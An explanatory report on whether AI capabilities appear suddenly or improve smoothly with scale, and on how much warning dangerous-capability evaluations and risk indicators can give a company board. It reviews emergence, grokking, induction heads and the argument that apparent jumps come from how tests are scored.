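# Sudden jumps or smooth trends in AI capabilities, and how much warning tests can give a company board

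## What a board watches, and what counts as warning

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have also published safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require the company to add safeguards or hold a model back. A company's board of directors, which oversees how management handles risk, can follow the test results from one model to the next and treat a rising score as early warning. This gives the board time to act only if scores climb for a while before an ability becomes dangerous. Researchers have argued since the early 2020s over whether to expect that gradual growth or abilities that appear suddenly in a new model.

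### Training, scale and loss

Most of the models at issue are large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text. Such a network begins as a mathematical function whose parameters, which may number in the billions, are set at random. Training runs text through the network and slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Developers don't put in facts or skills by hand. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a primer, they specify how the network learns and find out afterwards what it can do.

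The loss measures the model's error in this exercise. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model placed on the right token, and the overall loss is the average over a large body of text. The loss on a token is 1.39 when the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, 0.69 at one half, and zero at certainty.

Developers improve models' predictions mainly by scaling the models up, which means using more parameters, more training text and more compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token of text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which by that rule implies roughly 300 billion tokens.

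Loss falls with scale along a very regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Wei and colleagues cite curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of a model it has not yet trained, but it can't tell from that forecast whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers, let alone exploit a flaw in a web server. Scores on particular tasks have often changed far less evenly than loss, and the dispute over whether capabilities jump or improve smoothly starts from that mismatch.

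### Testing for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. In the simplest kind, evaluators give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as answering virology questions or breaking into practice computer systems, and record the share it completes. The result can depend heavily on how they give credit. If a model completes nine of the ten steps in a hacking exercise, an all-or-nothing score, which counts only fully correct tasks, gives it zero. A smooth score, which gives credit for partial progress (or for the probability placed on the right answer), might give it 90%.

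*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes methods that differ mostly in realism and in the resources they need. The least demanding method is to run a new model on standard question sets and compare it with an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more searching method tests one skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a pathogen. The most realistic method simulates a large part of the attack, for example by having novices attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model and comparing their success rates. Simulations take so many resources that the Forum doubts developers can run them on every model. The long, regular series of scores that a board is likely to see will therefore come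 mostly from tests that need fewer resources.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work, with models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-step task. A director would have read the first result alone as a warning, but not the second. Musheno judges danger by whether a capability "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so the same score can matter much more when the user is a well-equipped laboratory than when the user is a novice.

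Low scores are also less reliable than high ones. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly. CSET points out that asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. Testers who don't know such a technique will underrate the model.

### Thresholds

A threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a company has said it will act. OpenAI's safety framework has two. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. For hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, defines Critical as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover previously unknown flaws and work out attacks that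 use them, against a wide range of well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The definitions may still change, since OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework a month earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The level names were still in use that November, when CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* covered the next model rated Critical.

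These descriptions are in words, so somebody has to decide which test scores correspond to them. Some companies do this better than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of the published frameworks, gave one developer 10% on this criterion because its framework described benchmarks without saying what result would count as too high.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn a company's risk tolerance into a measurable threshold. The company first sets the tolerance, for instance no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then asks experts what a model would have to be able to do to raise the risk to that limit. One suggested question is which cyber task a model must master before a criminal gang's odds of getting malware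 into an S&P 500 company rise by ten percentage points. Success on that task becomes the threshold, and the company pairs it with the safeguards it must have in place when a model reaches it. The method relies heavily on expert guesswork, but the guesses are written down before the test results come in.

### The key risk indicator

Campos and colleagues call the measured signal a key risk indicator, a term they take from corporate risk management. Beasley, Branson and Hancock's *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (2010) defines it as a metric that gives an early signal of increasing exposure to a risk, and contrasts it with the performance indicators that fill most board papers. For a firm that sells on credit, last quarter's write-offs are a performance indicator, because the money has already gone. The published accounts of its 25 largest customers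 are a candidate risk indicator, because they tend to show financial trouble before a customer fails to pay.

Some indicators also give earlier warning than others. Beasley and colleagues use the example of a firm that might breach the conditions on its debt. Monitoring falling sales and cash shortages helps because they precede the breach, but trends in customers' industries or input prices come before the falling sales, so monitoring those gives managers more time. Management sets the trigger levels in advance, with a planned action for each, and the board typically sees a summary with the indicators coloured green, yellow or red.

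Evaluators can measure a test score the same way on each new model, and a company can set a trigger level for it, so a rising score looks like a natural candidate for a risk indicator. Whether it is one in the full sense depends on when it rises. It resembles the customers' deteriorating accounts if it climbs while the ability is still too weak to hurt anyone, but it is closer to the write-offs if it stays at zero until a model can carry out the whole attack. Beasley and colleagues warn that a badly designed indicator can give a false sense of security, and they want firms to keep checking how well each one predicts. The Frontier Model Forum says developers cannot yet reliably predict how gains on a given benchmark will translate into real-world abilities, although a sharp departure from the historical pattern is still informative.

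### Warning time

Warning time is the time between the first visible sign in a test series and when a model crosses the threshold. It is useful only if it exceeds the time the company needs to confirm the result, reach a decision and get safeguards working. If scores start to move in March and a model crosses the threshold in June, the company has three months of warning, which is too little if its safeguards take four months to build.

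A warning sign becomes visible only when someone runs the test, and confirming it then uses up some of the warning time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days, and that more thorough tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions.

The dates in the Astra case are easy to misread. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that evaluations "over the past few days" had led it to conclude, the night before, that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it announced that Astra met that level. The 25 days between those dates probably weren't warning time. OpenAI was gathering more evidence about a model it already had, so the gap seems to measure how long the company took to be sure. Any warning in the sense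 used here would have to come from before August, in the scores of earlier models or of Astra partway through training.

One measure that boards increasingly see is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The human time indicates the task's difficulty, and the model itself may finish in minutes. The measure converts passes and failures into a number that can keep growing, provided the evaluators have long enough tasks, so progress can be described by a doubling time. CSIS, citing a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every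 few months. If it doubled every four months, a two-hour horizon would become sixteen hours in a year.

### Three horizontal axes

Nearly every chart in this debate has some measure of performance on the vertical axis, but the horizontal axis varies. People often apply a conclusion from one chart to another without noticing that the horizontal axis has changed.

Much of the research concerns model size. Developers train a family of models, from small to large, on much the same recipe, and researchers plot a task score against parameters or training compute. Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability in this setting as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still frames the dispute as a question about what happens when size or compute crosses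 some point. That point differs between model families. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, Wei and colleagues report that above-chance scores emerged at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Google DeepMind's Gopher and only 70 billion for its later model Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar compute.

Other studies follow a single model through its training and plot performance against training steps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten runs at each size that differed only in their random starting numbers. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting 9 after seeing the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. The probability of the right answer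 stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, at a step that varied from run to run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never learned it. So with small models and a single run per size, the model size at which an ability seems to emerge is partly luck.

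A board sees neither of these, only charts that plot each finished model by release date. Successive models differ in size, but also in training data, in the methods used after the main training run, in the tools they can call and in how well testers have learned to prompt them.

A jump during training can vanish entirely from the calendar chart. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt change after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In a run the length of GPT-3's, that would fall within the first 2%, long before there was a finished model to show to anyone. (Staff inside the company are better placed here. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers have begun to build dashboards that track scores while training is under way.)

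Findings about how abilities change with model size don't transfer cleanly to a series of releases, partly because releases can be close together or far apart in size. Imagine an ability that goes from absent to reliable as compute triples. If each new model uses ten times the compute of the last, the board may see the ability absent in one release and reliable in the next. If each uses 25% more, about five releases fall within the rise, and the same ability looks gradual. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers who increase capabilities in small, planned increments usually face fewer surprises. An ability that improves smoothly with size may also jump from one release to the next because the developer found a better training method or gave the model new tools. Findings about size are therefore evidence for a board only to the extent that releases differ in scale.

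There are three competing views of what a board should expect. On the abruptness view, some abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up, and smaller models' scores don't predict them. On the scoring view, abilities improve smoothly, and the apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing or coarse scoring. On the consequence view, skills grow smoothly, but their dangerous use becomes possible suddenly, for example once a model is reliable enough to finish an attack without help.

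## The case that abilities appear abruptly as models grow

The view that abilities appear abruptly took shape in the first half of 2022, in papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3, but later statements of the view still draw on it.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues found it paradoxical that a model's loss is predictable but its skills are not. They argue that forecasts of loss make a larger model a fairly safe investment, so companies keep building larger models and discover their abilities afterwards.

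Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes on the same amount of text. The compute figures below come from Wei and colleagues.

| GPT-3 model size (parameters) | Training compute (operations) | Accuracy on three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million to 2.7 billion (five models) | 2.3 × 10²⁰ to 4.8 × 10²¹ | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8% |
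| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80% |

The five smallest models span a 21-fold range of compute, and an analyst who had seen only their results would have had no reason to expect larger models to be able to add. The 8% score at 13 billion parameters would have given some warning, but only because OpenAI happened to train a model of that size.

Scores for DeepMind's Gopher models rose with less warning. On the broad multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, where guessing earns 25%, the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. For a set of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

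A model's overall loss can fall smoothly while its individual skills jump. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of the text that goes into the loss. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition sum, and a larger model raises the probability it places on the right answer from 1% to 80%. The loss on those tokens would drop from 4.6 to 0.2, but the overall loss would drop by only about four millionths, too little to notice on a chart.

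### Flat curves that turn upward

Wei and colleagues wrote what has become the usual definition of an emergent ability. On a chart of score against scale, the score for such an ability stays near what guessing would achieve until some critical scale, then climbs well above it. They call this a phase transition, a term physicists use for changes such as water freezing, and they trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*.

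Several of the curves come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. On its arithmetic task (three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication), GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until about 10²³, roughly five times as much.

The clearest example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the problem, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations, also failed. Then Google scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations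 to train it, and the score jumped well above chance without the redesign. GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from flat scores, which is roughly what we would expect if abilities appear abruptly.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks, and on 45 no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because the results were too noisy. Smooth improvement was therefore nearly as common as emergence, even in the paper that made the case for emergence. A task's subject didn't help much in predicting its group. Reasoning tasks were not especially likely to be emergent, and mathematics, the source of the most famous examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. Wei and colleagues called the 45 flat tasks, which included sudoku,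 Python programming and finding checkmate in one move, prime candidates for future emergence.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also counts a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. Asking LaMDA to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only when the model had been trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. This complicates testing for danger, because a technique that failed on the last model may work on the next one.

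### Circuits that form during training

The usual proposal for why an ability would arrive suddenly is that the network forms a new circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. If a partly formed circuit is useless, scores will not rise until the whole circuit works. Researchers have watched something like this happen in two settings.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a very small network, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in arithmetic tables. One table, with 9,312 entries, covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. The researchers replaced each number with an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show which numbers were larger. They trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest.

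Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the table entries it was trained on right. On the entries it had not seen, it did little better than guess for about 100,000 steps, then improved until it got nearly all of them right at close to a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. It suggests that the network first memorised the half of the table it was trained on and found the underlying rule much later. In some networks that had learned modular addition, the researchers found that the internal representations of the numbers formed a circle, like the hours on a clock.

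A smooth score would not have helped an observer here, because the loss on the unseen entries rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000. By that measure, the network was getting worse until shortly before it improved. The rule may still form gradually inside the network while the scores stay flat.

How sudden this looks depends partly on the chart's axis. The rise looks almost vertical when each division is ten times the last. But the network stayed near the bottom for about 100,000 steps and then improved over as many as 900,000 more, so anyone testing it every 10,000 steps would have seen the improvement long before it was complete.

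The delay also depends on the set-up. Power and colleagues found it mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could learn the rule. With more data, the two scores rose roughly together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the size of the network's weights. Grokking therefore seems to depend on particular conditions rather than being a law of learning.

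The other case comes from real language models. An attention head is a component that picks out earlier tokens in the text for the model to use in its next prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a novel and the model reaches "Mrs" again, such a head finds what followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it. The head in the later layer, called the induction head, uses those records to find the match.

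Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has already read, by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed over the same period. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which an ability like addition would not do.

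Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning might appear together because of some other cause, so the researchers tested the link by changing the models. One-layer models can't form the two-stage circuit, and they showed no jump. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, the jump appeared. Disabling the induction heads in the simplest small models removed almost all of their in-context learning. For the larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence is only a correlation, based on about 15 saved copies of each model.

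*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, from 2025, fills part of that gap. When their induction heads were disabled, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

The timing of an abrupt change can still be predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears in a heavily simplified model grows roughly with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the wait. This result covers only one circuit in that simplified model.

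Grokking and induction heads show that a network of fixed size can acquire a computation over a short part of its training, but not that a large model has circuits that a small one lacks. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with about the same gain in each, so these heads can't be the reason the largest GPT-3 model can add and the small ones can't.

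A sudden jump during training could show up as a jump across model sizes in two ways. Developers often train every model in a family on a similar amount of text. If larger models form a given circuit sooner, as Baherwani and colleagues found on average in their small models, training may end before the circuit forms in the family's smaller models but after it forms in the larger ones. Some circuits may also need a larger network. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with a certain number of reasoning steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers, and the one-layer models that never formed induction heads are a small example. Both ideas are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that either explains the abilities on Wei and colleagues' charts.

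### From a flat line to no warning

The 2022 papers add up to an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Loss falls predictably with scale, but it averages over so much text that the arrival of one ability barely changes it.
2. Some abilities depend on a circuit that is of little use until it is complete.
3. Such a circuit forms only once a model is large enough, or has trained for long enough.
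4. Until then the model scores no better than guessing, however close it is to that point.
5. Therefore nobody can tell from a flat line of scores how near the jump is.

Suppose a company tests three successive models on attacks against a well-defended network, and all three score zero. If abilities appear abruptly, the scores would be the same whether the ability needed 10% more compute than the third model used or a thousand times more, so the company would learn only that the ability doesn't appear at the scales it has tested.

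Repeated zero scores on a test for an ability are, in one respect, mildly bad news. If a company is sure that the ability will appear somewhere in the next five tenfold increases in compute, and thinks each equally likely, the chance that it appears in the first is one in five. If two increases pass without it, the chance for the next is one in three. So a board that is confident the ability will eventually appear should get slightly more nervous as the zeros accumulate, though most people would find them reassuring. A board that thinks the ability may never appear can take some comfort from the same scores.

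When the jump arrives, the first model to score above zero may also be the first to cross the threshold, which leaves no warning time. Ganguli and colleagues concluded more generally in 2022 that harmful abilities absent from smaller models may emerge at scale, and that developers may find them hard to anticipate. Olsson and colleagues also worried that sudden changes from one scale to the next would make it harder for society to prepare.

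The claim about loss has strong support. The claim that a circuit is useless until complete holds up well for induction heads in small models, but much less is known about other abilities. The claim that circuits form only at a critical model size is the weakest, because researchers have seen circuits form over training time, not with increasing model size. The extension from abilities like addition to dangerous ones like hacking is an analogy, and Ganguli and colleagues describe the abilities in their own examples as "relatively anodyne".

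### What the authors conceded

Wei and colleagues were fairly open about the weaknesses in their case. They wrote that there were few compelling explanations for emergence. They acknowledged that a test that accepts only exact answers can make steady gains look like a jump, though they doubted that this fully explained the jumps. Two of them had decided together which tasks counted as emergent, and they acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of judgment.

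"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also concedes that the scale at which an ability appears can fall as training methods improve. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although both had used more compute. Better training data or a different design may be the reason, but nobody ran the expensive experiments that would settle it. Similarly, researchers first found that instruction training worked only from 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

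Better data can make an ability appear in a smaller model, which weakens the idea of a critical size. This shouldn't reassure a board, because a company that tests carefully only after a big increase in scale would miss an ability that appeared earlier.

Another weakness is that the models are far apart in size. Gopher's family has no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold gap in compute, and Chinchilla's has none between 7 billion and 70 billion, a 66-fold gap. Both families go from guessing to well above chance on the general knowledge test within those gaps, but a steady climb could have produced the same results. The GPT-3 addition curve is better evidence because it has a point partway up, though that point also makes the rise look less abrupt.

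### How the view reads now

The view still appears in recent surveys in nearly its original form. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) compare emergent abilities to phase transitions and write that they appear abruptly when scaling reaches a certain level. But they also say that a sharp curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), they look instead for a mechanism, meaning a compact circuit that tracks the ability, changes the behaviour when researchers tamper with it, and explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Induction heads in small models come close to meeting that standard. According to the survey, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against it.

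Claims in new experimental papers have also become more cautious. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes its results as consistent with phase transitions but adds that it covers too few models for a definite conclusion.

Another version of the claim places the threshold in a model's loss rather than its size. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* states that a model stays at chance on a difficult task until its loss falls below a particular value. Berti and colleagues describe the experiment behind this version, in which Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On several of the twelve tasks, including school mathematics, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then rose sharply. Loss predicted the score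 well whatever the model's size.

This version covers both kinds of jump, since a model can reach a given loss by being larger or by training for longer. It would also be useful to a company, which can forecast loss. But somebody has to find the critical value for each ability, and the obvious way is to test a model that has already passed it. For an ability that no model has yet shown, the company could forecast when its next model will reach a given loss, but not whether that loss is low enough for the ability to appear.

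## The case that sudden jumps come from how tests are scored

Wei and colleagues' evidence for sudden jumps depends on how tests turn a model's answers into scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this step produces many of the apparent jumps while the models themselves improve steadily. They attributed the jumps to scores that distort steady progress, tests with too few questions to detect a small success rate, and model families with too few sizes. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and remains the central statement of the scoring view.

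### Getting ten tokens right in a row

Since the loss on a token is −ln *p*, a loss that falls smoothly as models grow means that *p*, the probability of the right token, rises smoothly too. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss fall as a power of the number of parameters, *N*:

loss = (*N*/*c*)ᵅ, and therefore *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)ᵅ)

Here *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks towards zero and *p* climbs towards 1. The argument holds for any smooth curve, and this one is convenient.

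Suppose the answer to a test question is *L* tokens long and is scored all-or-nothing. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*ᴸ, which is *L* copies of *p* multiplied together. For a ten-token answer, the numbers are as follows.

| Probability of each right token (*p*) | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
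|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

On a 100-question test, five models with these probabilities would pass about 0, 3, 11, 35 and 60 questions. Someone who saw only the pass rates would think the second model was barely better than the first and the fourth was much better than the third. But the second model gets two fewer tokens wrong per answer than the first, while the fourth gets only one fewer wrong than the third.

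For such tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues use a smooth alternative, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the right one. It is roughly *L* × (1 − *p*), so it falls in proportion to the error rate.

Multiple-choice tests distort results in a different way. The usual rule gives a point if the model places its highest probability on the correct option. With two options, a model that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 on the correct one goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct answer, would move only from 0.26 to 0.24. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theory text, describes the general case as a continuous hidden score and a benchmark that reports only whether that score has reached a cutoff.

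But a cutoff on each question makes the average jump only if many questions flip from wrong to right at about the same model size, which can happen when the questions are equally hard. If a hundred questions flip at a hundred different sizes, the average climbs gradually. So the multiple-choice rule seems a weaker explanation than exact matching, at least for tests that mix easy and hard questions.

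### How steep a jump the formula allows

The formula hides early progress well, but it is less useful for explaining how steep the rise is once it becomes visible. Taking logarithms gives ln(exact match) = −*L* × loss, so *L* cancels out when we divide the result for one model size by the result for another. A longer answer therefore delays the rise to a larger model but doesn't make it steeper on a chart where each division of model size is ten times the last.

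If the loss on the answer tokens halved with every tenfold increase in model size, exact match would take a roughly 500-fold increase to go from 1% to 50%, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3's three-digit addition went from 8% to 80% when the model grew about thirteenfold, so by the same arithmetic the loss on those answer tokens must have fallen about elevenfold. All-or-nothing scoring can account for the flat part of the curve, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 got better at addition so quickly between those two sizes.

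### The independence assumption

The step from *p* to *p*ᴸ assumes that a mistake on one token makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is not true, and defend it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. (They introduce one step of the fuller derivation as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry".)

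If errors were perfectly correlated, so that a model got either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would equal *p* and the distortion would disappear. Real models fall somewhere between this and fully independent errors. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate at a few key tokens and that models rarely get the rest wrong. If a model gets three tokens of a ten-token answer right half the time each, and always gets the other seven right, its chance of a perfect answer is 0.125, over a hundred times the 0.001 in the table.

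In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report that the simple formula, which assumes independent errors, also fits more recent models poorly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, adding binary numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A formula that lets errors build up together fit much better. It gives accuracy near 100% on short tasks, then a decline that is slower at great lengths than repeated multiplication would give. Even that formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model follow a fixed procedure. They suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

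These experiments varied the length of the task, not the size of the model, so they don't test the scoring view directly. They do suggest that *p*ᴸ overstates the distortion for long answers. The general point still holds, because getting a long answer entirely right is much harder than getting one token right, but the formula is too imprecise to calculate exactly when a model will pass.

### Too few questions

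A model with a low success rate can also score zero on a small test. Schaeffer and colleagues use "resolution" to mean the smallest difference a test can detect. For a pass rate, the resolution is 1 divided by the number of questions. They compare this to estimating a coin's chance of heads from two tosses, which can only give 0, 50% or 100%.

In the table, the model with *p* = 0.5 gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. It would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. Testers would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. A zero on 100 questions is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Many tests are smaller than that. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues counted as emergent has only 32 questions, so a single lucky answer moves the score by three percentage points.

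Writing thousands of new questions is expensive, so *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used more answers to each existing question. The researchers had the model answer repeatedly until it succeeded once or twice, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate as successes divided by attempts. They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. In small models, they found success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have scored as zero. The rates rose steadily with model size.

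One of their tasks was Emoji Movie, which asks the model to name a film from a string of emoji. Researchers often cite it as a case of emergence. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was right 0.26% of the time, so on a 100-question test with one answer per question, it would have scored zero about three times in four.

The steady rise also made forecasts possible. Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that the largest model in one series would pass 5.987% of a set of programming problems, and it passed 5.990%. That was their best result. The same method predicted 0.31% on Emoji Movie, which was about a fifth too high. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the one before it, a much smaller increase than those that produced the famous jumps.

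Some results stayed hard to predict even with finer measurement. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that asked models to pick up deliberately odd patterns. Three were too hard for the smallest models to give usable results. On the other five, the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts, and the rate of improvement grew with model size. They call this accelerated emergence and warn that a curve fitted to the early stages could miss what comes later. They also proved that having several steps in a task can't cause it. If success at each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits the model, so progress slows down. They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, and that a circuit that improves quickly with size eventually takes over from a weaker one. They describe their own check of this idea as superficial.

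A tiny success rate can matter because an attacker may be able to keep trying. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 0.1% success rate would probably score zero on a 100-question test, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses how to estimate such figures for up to 1,000 attempts when testers can run only about 100 per problem. Repetition would help much less if attackers couldn't tell which attempt worked, or if failures set off an alarm.

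### Too few models

A score that rises gradually looks like a jump if nobody has trained a model in the middle of the rise. A developer with only the second and fifth models in the table would see the exact-match score go from 3% to 60% in one step. The Gopher and Chinchilla families have wide gaps between models, so their jumps could also be gradual rises.

Schaeffer and colleagues' own evidence has the same weakness. They used the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and the leap in arithmetic happens between those two. They call progress across the four models smooth, but they are drawing a line between points that are very far apart.

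Berti and colleagues describe a re-analysis of a much larger set of models from a public leaderboard, with 1,186 tested on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. This fits the scoring view, although pooling models from many developers could also smooth out jumps that happen at a different model size in each family.

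### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the best-known example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested the models on ten arithmetic tasks. The largest model was reliable at two-digit sums, usually right with three digits, and right a significant fraction of the time with four or five. Accuracy fell as the sums got longer, as *p*ᴸ predicts, though longer sums may also be harder for other reasons.

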